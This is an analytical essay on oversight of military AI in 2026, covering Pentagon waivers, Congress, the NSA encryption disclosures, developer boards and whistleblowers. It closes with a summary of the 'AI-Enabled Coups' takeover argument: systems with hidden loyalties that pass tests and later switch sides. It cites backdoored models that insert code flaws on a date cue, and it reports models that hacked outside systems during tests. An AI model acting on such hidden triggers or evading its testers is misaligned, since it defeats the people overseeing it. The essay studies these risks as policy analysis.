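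Inspectors general usually review a project after the contract is signed. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general audited an Army project with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, to build headsets that lay computer images over a soldier's view. The audit found that program officials had not set basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset. The auditors had identified the right problem, but they had no power to stop the spending. At a 2023 hearing, a congressman revealed that most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the program had cost about $1.5 billion. Anduril took it over in 2025.

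An inspector general's independence depends partly on job security. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

### A board to remove "blockers"

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, called several of these checks "blockers". It set up the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute, including rules on testing, contracting and hiring. The Hudson Institute says the board meets monthly to hear from the people trying to put AI into use, and approvingly describes it as existing "to say 'No' to the bureaucracy". The strategy also aims to put leading models into military use within 30 days of their public release.

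The Pentagon argues that delay is itself dangerous. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says that the department now treats barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Reviewers can easily overlook deaths that a delayed tool might have prevented, because nobody investigates them the way they would investigate deaths caused by a faulty tool.

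Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool that warns of incoming drones would save two soldiers a month, so a six-month review would lead to 12 deaths. If the tool has a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 100 people, skipping the review would lead to five deaths on average, and the Pentagon should skip it. Now suppose that the tool chooses targets and the chance of such a fault is 20 percent. Skipping the review would then lead to 20 deaths on average, and the Pentagon should wait, provided that the review would catch the fault. The case for speed is therefore better for defensive tools than for targeting, and an official cannot apply it without some estimate of the risk, which usually comes from testing.

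Tillipman's reply is about whether the Pentagon can make such estimates. She told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building ways to test systems throughout their lives. She noted that the strategy lets the board waive a requirement but mentions no other safeguard to replace it. She also argues that the strategy requires more judgment from contracting staff just as retirements, buyouts and layoffs are reducing their numbers. For example, staff are supposed to favor models with "objectivity", but the strategy provides no method for measuring it.

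An article in War on the Rocks suggests that both sides have a point. It calls the removal of these barriers long overdue but insufficient, and leaves open whether the department "can evaluate what it deploys before it deploys it". Some rules deserved to go, and a board that hears from users is a sensible way to find them. But the Pentagon halved its test office before it created the board, so it expanded its power to waive checks while reducing its ability to tell which ones it could safely waive. The board would be easier to defend if each waiver had an end date, included a substitute check and was sent to Congress.

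### Money and the annual defense acts

Congress's oldest power over the military is its control of spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, within $26 million of the president's request. Within that total, the committee added money for munitions, drones and other priorities. But a developer's $200 million agreement is less than 0.02 percent of the bill, and the Pentagon spreads its AI spending across many programs, some of them classified. Lawmakers can more easily forbid any spending for a stated purpose than adjust the funding for one such agreement.

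The annual defense authorization act sets policy for the Pentagon. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, deals with AI mainly by requiring plans and reports:

- The Pentagon must tell the congressional defense committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, and give the reason and the duration.
- A team from across the department must write a standard method for assessing its AI models.
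- A steering committee must prepare for more advanced AI, including systems that match people at most mental work. According to LawAI, its tasks include a forecast of where the technology is heading and a policy for evaluating and governing it.

The duty to report waivers is the most useful of the three because it gives Congress information about a particular weapon. Even so, Congress could cancel a waiver only by passing another law.

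The fiscal 2027 act is close to a final vote. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4 after heated debates about the Iran war and how the Pentagon buys weapons (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The two chambers then had to agree on one text. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the open friction between Congress and the Pentagon at the time.

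The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appears to be the negotiated text. It is dated December 8 and still needed votes in both chambers. It has sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, and on an alternative way of testing some programs. Its titles on procurement and research also cover autonomous defenses against small drones and the autonomy of unmanned ships, but no section there sets a general limit on autonomous weapons. A later title could set such a limit, so these section headings do not show whether the Senate panel's rules survived.

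Congress has made less progress on domestic surveillance. The main fight of 2026 was over renewing Section 702, whose rules don't depend on which software the government uses. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to use the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. The act is a practical vehicle because Congress passes one every year, but negotiators can drop provisions in private.

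The Pentagon's buying rules set limits on military AI where Congress has not. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* notes that such a large customer's requirements can become rules for the whole industry. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, wants Congress to set the limits instead, as do Tillipman and Duffy.

### Hearings, briefings and divided principals

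Committees can also ask questions, though the value of an answer depends on who asks. In October 2026 Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia requested a closed-door briefing on President Trump's use of AI chatbots. They cited reports that Trump had asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture. They also listed as examples of AI misuse the deadly strike on an Iranian elementary school and a misidentified ship that the military had prepared to intercept. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, says they wanted the briefing by November 11.

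Their letter relied on press reports, which suggests that they had learned little through official channels. Both men were ranking members, who lead the minority party on a committee and can ask for documents but generally cannot subpoena them. The next Congress may be more demanding. At a hearing in early December, House Democrats signaled that they planned to investigate AI companies whose models had hacked outside systems during tests, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

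Disagreement of this kind gives an agent room to choose. Suppose the president wants new models in use after 30 days of testing, the House wants 60 and the Senate wants 120. A new law needs all three to agree, unless two-thirds of both chambers override a veto. If the Pentagon tests for 45 days, both chambers would like more, but the president would veto a longer period. If it tests for 90 days, the president and the House would like less, but the Senate would refuse to shorten it. The Pentagon can therefore choose any period from 30 to 120 days without being overruled by a new law. It would lose that freedom if all three wanted about 60 days.

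The example leaves out threats, budgets and personal loyalty. These factors help explain why the Air Force lost two of the disputes Harnly studied even though its principals disagreed. The example also treats the Pentagon as neutral between the president and Congress, but only the president can fire the secretary of defense at any time.

The executive branch can also choose which part of Congress to answer. Each chamber has separate committees for the armed services, intelligence and spending, and all six may have a claim to hear about a classified AI program. A secretary can brief the friendliest committee and say that Congress has been informed. The Atomic Energy Commission was less able to do this because a single joint committee handled most of its business.

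### Who heard first about weaknesses in encryption

In 2026 AI developers learned something that the government badly needed to know. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The public account developed over several days:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From summer | Developers discuss their progress privately with the Trump administration |
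| December 2 | The NSA urges a faster move to newer encryption and cites the companies' disclosures |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |
| December 6–7 | News outlets report that the government asked developers to pause this research |
| December 8 | The NSA says it is not slowing AI |
| December 10 | Date set for a House subcommittee hearing on AI and encryption |

PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes the NSA on "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems now in use. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told "the US government" about the weaknesses and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said these were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards, which can also withstand quantum computers. They did not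 name the affected systems or publish their methods.

Accounts of the request to pause differ. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the developers to stop this line of work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) adds that the agency was considering tighter restrictions. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency then pushed back on these accounts. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency would not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. The accounts are compatible, since an agency could ask for a pause in one field and still maintain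 that it was not slowing AI in general.

There is no public evidence that anyone told Congress before December 2. The joint statement mentions only the government, and VandeHei describes months of private talks between the developers and the administration. The NSA must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", so it may have briefed them in secret, but nobody has said so. The developers have no such duty. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses for the December 10 hearing, none from the NSA or a frontier AI developer. The list shows little about secret briefings, but it means members will question people who did not make the discoveries or handle the disclosure.

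The developers had good reasons to tell the executive branch first. The NSA has the experts to judge such a finding and can start protecting government networks, while every additional person who knows about a weakness could leak it. But the NSA has a conflict of interest, because it protects American codes and also breaks foreign ones, and an undisclosed weakness can help it break foreign codes. The intelligence committees are small and used to handling secrets, so telling their leaders within days would have added little risk. It would also have given someone outside the executive branch a chance to ask why the public warning took until December.

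The reported pause also raises a question about legal authority. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and thinks it sensible. The decisions may well have been right, but courts and voters cannot easily examine a request that has no published legal basis. Such a request is also hard for developers to refuse, since the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was excluding Anthropic from its supply chain at the same time. The developers did object mildly in public, in a joint statement endorsing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

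Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, praised the cooperation and reminded the companies of commitments they had made in a "White House Accord". An accord between companies and a president can work quickly, but Congress did not write this one, and the next president could abandon it.

### Europe's military exemption and lawsuits for records

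Foreign regulation will not fill many of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law of its kind, does not apply to AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to member countries, which limited lawmakers' power to cover these uses. A general-purpose model that a developer also sells to European businesses must still meet the act's rules for such models, and the most powerful ones must be tested for serious risks. Those tests may expose faults that also matter to a military, but the act gives European regulators no authority over how a military uses the model.

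American contracts do little to protect Europeans either. The University of Oxford points out that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms prohibit mass surveillance of foreign nationals, and that the companies and the Pentagon negotiated their safeguards without congressional oversight.

In the United States, anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses or takes too long. One such lawsuit led to the release of the developers' 2025 agreements with the Pentagon, but the government blacked out many of the pages. Agencies can withhold classified information, and a 2019 Supreme Court ruling gave them more freedom to withhold business information that a company normally keeps private. A developer's test results could fall under either exception. A judge can inspect the withheld pages, but this often takes years, by which time the military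 may have replaced the model.

A lawsuit also cannot produce a record that nobody kept. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives wants agencies to save AI prompts and answers when officials rely on them for decisions, but that each agency judges when an exchange is important enough to save. An analyst who asks a model about a possible target and then closes the window may leave nothing for an inspector general, a committee or a court to examine. Raskin and Garcia argue that the president's own exchanges with chatbots are presidential records. If so, the White House must preserve them, but the public generally cannot request them until five years after he leaves office.

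## Company boards, staff and people who move between labs and the military

An AI developer's directors and employees can learn about a military contract long before an inspector or a congressional committee does. A company's board can order its executives to turn a contract down and replace them if they refuse. Whether a board would do so depends largely on who chooses the directors, which differs greatly among the four main developers.

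### Who could stop a defense contract

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 but gave the buyers little power. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes two special shares that carry control but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold the other through a jointly owned company. It gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. The founders' share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90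 days.

The trust's published powers do not include a veto over military work, although it looks like the natural body to hold one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A Wall Street Journal article carried in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) adds that the trust can block some important decisions, on terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Those decisions might include a Pentagon contract, but outsiders cannot check because, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes, the trust agreement is not public. Employees also hold a class of shares that votes on a few matters, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

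The trustees elect their own successors. Two of the four current trustees work close to national security: Richard Fontaine runs a defense think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. They could question a defense contract more intelligently than most directors, but they may also be more willing to approve one.

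The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that sells OpenAI's models. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. This is the strongest published check at any of the four developers, but it concerns models rather than customers. If the committee thought a model safe enough to release, it probably could not block the Pentagon from buying it to analyze Americans' location data.

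The committee's independence was also weak at first, because the foundation and the company had almost the same directors. Delaware's attorney general gave OpenAI a year to put at least two people on the foundation's board who do not sit on the company's, including the committee's chair (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since joined the foundation's board and the committee. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he attends the company's board only as a nonvoting observer. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that criticized the restructuring, notes that a gap remains because only the foundation can appoint company directors, but others can remove them.

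Google has an ordinary corporate board. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Google has made special promises, but nobody outside the company could enforce them. When it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders reportedly secured a promise that the military would never use their technology. Google now sells DeepMind's models to the Pentagon.

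Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, where he has most of the votes. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but it dropped that status in 2024. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen examine Musk's conflicts of interest and discuss requiring AI startups to have a board committee on security and safety. Without such an independent body, one person can approve or refuse a military use, as Musk did when he declined to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea.

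| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Closest thing to a veto over military work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses most, the founders' share the rest | Undisclosed power of the trust to block some decisions |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The safety committee's power to halt a model's release |
| Google | Shareholders, with the founders holding about half the votes | The board's general authority over executives |
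| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders, with Musk holding most of the votes | Musk's own decision |

None of the four has published a rule that gives a particular body a veto over defense contracts. A government therefore could not rely on these boards to restrain military use, and the Pentagon could not easily predict which boards would try to do so.

### What a stock listing changes

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In June, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork to go public (ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026)).

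Defense contracts have so far been too small to give new shareholders much reason to push these companies toward military work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. Its two-year Pentagon agreement was capped at $200 million, slightly more than one day's revenue. SpaceX, however, also launches military satellites, so a quarrel over Grok could endanger much larger contracts.

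Listed companies have more to lose from a public fight with the government. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Shareholders can't vote Amodei out over such a dispute, but they can sell their shares. Employees own stock too, so a falling price would lower their pay and make it harder to hire. But a listing also lets employees sell their shares, and someone with several million dollars can afford to resign on principle.

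Public benefit status offers limited help. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Executives could cite that purpose to sign a Pentagon contract if they think democracies need better weapons, or to refuse it if they fear surveillance. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for balancing profit and public benefit badly, so people harmed by a military use could not. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly. Anthropic passed one such test in February when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but it did not yet have public shareholders.

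### Executives in uniform and generals on boards

In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, a rank that career officers usually take about 16 years to reach. They formed a unit called Detachment 201. The four were:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
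- Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab

The Army excused them from basic training and expected about 120 hours of service a year, some of it remote. They were to advise on using commercial technology and recruiting technical staff. The Army said they would stay out of projects that could benefit their employers and would not pass information to those employers.

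A federal criminal law also bars officials from taking part in a specific matter that affects their employer's finances, but that law does not always cover general advice. If Sankar told the Army to buy software faster and build less of its own, Palantir would be among the companies most likely to gain, even if he never named it. Meta's position was awkward from the start because, two weeks before Bosworth took his oath, it had announced that it would work with Anduril on headsets for soldiers.

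Movement from the military to companies is older and more common than the reverse. General Paul Nakasone led the NSA until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that June. A 2017 law bars retired generals of his rank from lobbying the Pentagon for two years, but it does not stop them from joining a supplier's board. Privacy advocates disliked the appointment because Nakasone had run the agency whose surveillance they opposed. He also knows how much surveillance is still allowed when a ban covers only what is done "intentionally", and few other directors could have explained this to OpenAI's negotiators.

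Anthropic set up an advisory council of former officials in August 2025, including Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense, and the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester. Early in 2026 the company added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. It also explored taking investment from a fund led by Donald Trump Jr., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Liddell now sits on the board's safety and risk committee with the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

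Other links last as long as a contract. OpenAI promised to place engineers with security clearances alongside government staff, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" (OpenAI). OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon also planned a working group of leaders from AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. Such a group lets officials hear about a fault in a model from several companies at once. But if it meets in private, the companies and the Pentagon can agree on rules that Congress and smaller competitors had no chance to question.

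### How many people cross over

Most counts of these moves cover other companies or earlier years:

| Who counted | What they found | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office | 14 large defense contractors employed about 1,700 recent former Pentagon officials in 2019 | Covers traditional contractors |
| Quincy Institute | 26 of the 32 four-star officers who retired from mid-2018 to mid-2023 went to work for the arms industry | Counts advisers and directors as well as employees |
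| Google Transparency Project | Nearly 250 moves between Google and government during the Obama administration | Covers all of government; a critic of Google, with funding from its rival Oracle |

No comparable count seems to exist for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so it is impossible to say whether their ties to the military are unusually close for their size. Individual cases show only that people move both ways. Doug Beck left Apple to run the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office in 2023, and Josh Marcuse left the staff of a Pentagon advisory board for Google in 2020. Eric Schmidt chaired that board while he was still executive chairman of Alphabet.

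### Do these ties spread civilian values?

Janowitz hoped that contact with civilian society would keep soldiers' values close to the public's. Detachment 201 could help a little with that if its members told officers plainly what AI cannot do. Contact can also give a company support from people the military trusts. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, reached much the same technical judgment as Amodei. During the Anthropic dispute, he wrote that no current language model belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, as quoted in Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era*.

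But a company can also adopt its customer's values. At an OpenAI staff meeting on February 27, the speakers included Sasha Baker, a former senior Pentagon official who leads the company's national security policy, and Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security work for the government. According to Fortune (2026), one of them said that Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down because Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly with his blog posts. That may have been accurate and useful to know, but it also taught employees to see public criticism as a mistake in handling a customer.

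The fear that buyer and seller will merge is most serious when the same few people advise on what to buy, help sell it and later judge whether it worked. Schmidt's two roles came close to that. Anthropic's experience is evidence against such a merger, because the company was excluded despite having a council full of former officials and a director from Trump's White House. Such ties may help a company get a hearing from some officials without securing their agreement.

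Moves between AI developers and the military can encourage a company to hire whoever is close to the current administration. That is nearer to Huntington's fear of control by one faction than to Janowitz's hope for a military integrated with civilian society. A public register of people who make these moves would be a simple first step. It would be more useful if it listed the decisions each person must stay out of, since a promised "firewall" is hard to check without knowing which decisions it covers.

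### The 2026 letter and the resignations

In late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter urging their leaders to reject the Pentagon's demands on domestic mass surveillance and on killing without human oversight. More than 200 signed early on, and the number kept growing. The signers argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in.

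They describe a real bargaining problem. Suppose both companies would prefer to keep a limit, but each would rather drop it than lose the contract to the other. If each expects the other to give in, both will. A letter signed by staff at both companies gives executives some evidence that their rival also faces pressure to hold firm. It cannot bind either company, and it did nothing about xAI, which had already accepted "all lawful use".

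The results were mixed. Altman told his staff on February 27 that he wanted to keep the limits Anthropic had sought and to calm the dispute, and OpenAI signed its own agreement that night. After the backlash, OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause. Noam Brown, one of its leading researchers, wrote on March 3 that the company would hold off on serving the NSA and other military intelligence agencies to allow time to address possible surveillance loopholes "through the democratic process". Employees probably contributed to these changes, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT at the time, so nobody can separate the two effects.

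Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in early March. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had deserved more deliberation than they got. She supported a role for AI in national security and objected mainly to how quickly the company had made the decision. Altman had already conceded that the deal was rushed. At Anthropic, by contrast, the prospect of resignations made it harder for Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms. Fortune (2026) reported that outside commentators expected some employees to leave if he did.

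Google's record suggests that employees have lost some of their power since the Maven protest of 2018. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Two years later it signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon despite a letter from more than 600 employees. Google could drop a small contract in 2018 without much harm to itself, but by 2026 its competitors were all selling to the military, and the Pentagon had just shown what it might do to a company that refused.

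Even if employees regained that power, their veto would be no more a form of civilian control than a chief executive's, because nobody elected them. Employees have a better democratic claim when they tell the public or Congress something that officials have concealed, because elected representatives can then decide what to do about it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who tell outsiders about a problem can lose their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety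 concerns or speaking out.

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that tests what AI models can do. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

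Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a rule on confidential information while trying in good faith to help an evaluator. Outsiders cannot tell how serious any breach was without seeing the messages. The reported dispute concerned METR, not the military, but it is also relevant to defense projects, where employees handle far more sensitive information. After October, those employees have reason to wonder whether talking to an independent tester could end their careers. OpenAI could reduce that doubt by agreeing in writing with each evaluator on what its researchers may share, and by letting someone outside the researchers' chain of management judge alleged breaches.

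### Reporting a problem on a classified network

Federal law protects a defense contractor's employees from retaliation if they tell Congress, an inspector general or some other officials about a violation of law related to the contract, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law doesn't protect leaks to the press, and giving a journalist classified information can be a crime. Work for intelligence agencies falls under separate rules with narrower reporting channels.

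These protections cover an engineer who discovers an illegal search, but they are less help if the engineer discovers that the Pentagon is using a model to track thousands of Americans with purchased data and its lawyers consider that lawful. An "any lawful use" clause therefore weakens internal reporting as well as the company's own limits. Employees could once report such a use as a breach of contract, but it may no longer break any rule.

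State law does not fill the gap. Since January 2026, California law has protected some AI safety employees who report catastrophic risks, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people inside a company who can hear a complaint. Federal security rules require a contractor's top managers to hold clearances but let the company exclude other directors from classified information by formal resolution, provided those directors cannot harm its performance of classified contracts. A board could therefore include several people chosen for their independence, none of whom is allowed to know what the company's model does for the military.

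A few engineers who spend every day with the same customer will gradually adopt its view of which errors are tolerable unless someone can challenge their judgment. Published research and criticism from peers give engineers on commercial products some protection from this, but on a classified network it would have to come from reviewers inside the program. OpenAI's cleared safety researchers are useful for this purpose, provided they can take a concern to at least one cleared director without going through the managers who run the Pentagon account.

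### Is AI work a profession?

Doctors and lawyers have another source of support when an employer asks for something improper, because their profession can punish them for agreeing. Huntington thought a profession needed three things: expertise, a responsibility to society and a sense of belonging to a body with its own standards. AI engineers have the expertise. Many feel the responsibility, as the 2026 letter shows, but no common body decides what that responsibility requires.

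| | Doctors | Civil engineers on public works | AI engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| License to practice | Required | Required for the engineer in charge | None |
| Code of conduct | Enforced by licensing boards | Enforced by licensing boards | Voluntary |
| Worst professional penalty | Loss of the right to practice | Loss of the right to approve designs | Expulsion from a society that few employers require anyone to join |

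Licensing strengthens an engineer's refusal because the employer cannot give the job to someone outside the profession. If one engineer won't approve an unsafe bridge, any other licensed engineer who approves it risks losing their license. AI engineers have no such license, so if one refuses to sign off on a targeting test, the developer can ask a colleague who does not face that risk.

The United States offered a licensing exam for software engineers from 2013 to 2019, but only 81 people took it, largely because employers did not require it. A license for all AI engineers would probably do no better, and the field changes too quickly for a standard exam to measure much. Congress or the Pentagon could instead require a named, qualified person to approve the test results for each model used in targeting, and protect that person from being fired for refusing. This rule would cover a few dozen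 people at first, and the government would still decide whether to use the model.

A large employer can also influence a profession's code of ethics. In 2015 an independent investigation found that officials of the American Psychological Association had worked with the Pentagon to keep the association's ethics rules loose enough for psychologists to take part in interrogations of terrorism suspects. The association's council then voted 157 to 1 to forbid psychologists from participating in national security interrogations. Psychologists had licenses and a written code throughout, but the code changed only after journalists and dissenting members had spent years exposing what it allowed.

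## What changes when AI replaces people who could refuse an order

An employer can usually replace an engineer or a psychologist who refuses to help. But someone who wants to seize a government needs soldiers, police officers, technicians and clerks, and most of them have to cooperate at the same time. If AI systems did their work, far fewer people could refuse.

### Why a coup needs cooperation

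The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed participants in successful and failed coups in Ghana. In *Seizing Power* (2014), he argued that a coup is more like a coordination problem than a battle or an election. Most officers want to avoid fighting other soldiers and to end up on the winning side. A commander who joins a failed coup may be tried for treason, and one who resists a successful coup may lose his post or his life, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters seize the broadcasting station early to announce that they have already won, and the coup succeeds if enough officers believe them.

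On this account, a coup can succeed with few active supporters, but only if a great many other people stand aside. It can collapse quickly once some of them visibly refuse to.

In August 1991, a committee that included the Soviet defense minister and the head of the KGB announced that it was taking over from Mikhail Gorbachev, whom it was holding in Crimea. The committee had tanks in Moscow and controlled state television, yet the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, denouncing the coup from on top of a tank. The plotters then prepared to storm the parliament building where Yeltsin was working. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was to lead the assault, refused to take part, and several army commanders stalled. The defense minister ordered the troops out of Moscow on August 21, and the coup was over.

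Accounts of who refused what may be unreliable. Participants gave them after the coup had failed, when it was useful to have been on the right side, and the plotters hesitated to give a clear order. But the assault never came, and the committee had no other force it could rely on to carry it out.

American military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys one risks conviction if a court-martial finds that it was. The presumption does not cover an order to commit an obvious crime. Soldiers who carry out an order that a person of ordinary sense would know to be unlawful cannot use the order as a defense. A court-martial applied that standard when it convicted Lieutenant William Calley of the 1968 murders of villagers at My Lai.

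*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent in which a president orders Navy SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. The team would have a duty to refuse, whether or not the president could be prosecuted. The paper quotes law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of punishing subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials".

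Human refusal is an unreliable check. Some of Calley's men at My Lai refused to shoot, but others fired. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, about 65 percent of volunteers gave what they thought was the maximum electric shock because a man in a lab coat told them to continue. AI models can be obedient in the same way, according to *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks*, a 2026 test based on Milgram's. The main argument for relying on human refusal is that a large plot needs so many people that a minority can stop it by refusing.

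Suppose an unlawful order goes to 20 units, each commander has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and three refusals would stop the plan. If the commanders decide independently, there is about a 32 percent chance of at least three refusals. Now suppose 20 copies of one AI model replace them, the model also has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and all the copies respond alike. The chance of stopping the plan falls to 10 percent, because the copies in effect make one decision.

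The example leaves out that real commanders watch one another, so one refusal makes the next more likely. But by the same calculation, if the designers built a model that refused such orders 95 percent of the time, its copies would be a much better safeguard than the commanders.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, take over an established democracy. Davidson also discusses the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

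1. AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and technical staff.
2. Leaders replace many of these people because the systems are cheaper, faster or better at the job.
3. The systems are loyal to one person. A head of government might demand this openly. Someone at a developer might build it in secretly, so that the systems pass their tests and change sides later.
4. A few people have sole access to the strongest systems and use them to plan, persuade, break into computers and design weapons, while everyone else has weaker ones.
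5. The group takes power without asking many people to help, and needs few of them to keep it.

Not every step has to happen. A president with openly loyal systems would not need secret loyalties, while an AI executive with no army probably would. The steps also differ in how far they depend on predictions:

| Step | What is already possible | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | Models analyze intelligence, suggest targets and write software | AI forces that can hold a capital without people to supply, repair and guard them |
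| Loyalty to one person | Developers shape what a model refuses, and researchers have hidden behavior that a cue switches on | A hidden loyalty that survives years of testing and works at the decisive moment |
| Sole access | Developers hold back or restrict their strongest models | A lead big enough to overpower a state |

The evidence on hidden behavior comes from experiments. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Unlike the researchers, who had planted the behavior themselves, a military tester would not know which cue to try. But inserting a flaw on cue is much simpler than coordinating a coup.

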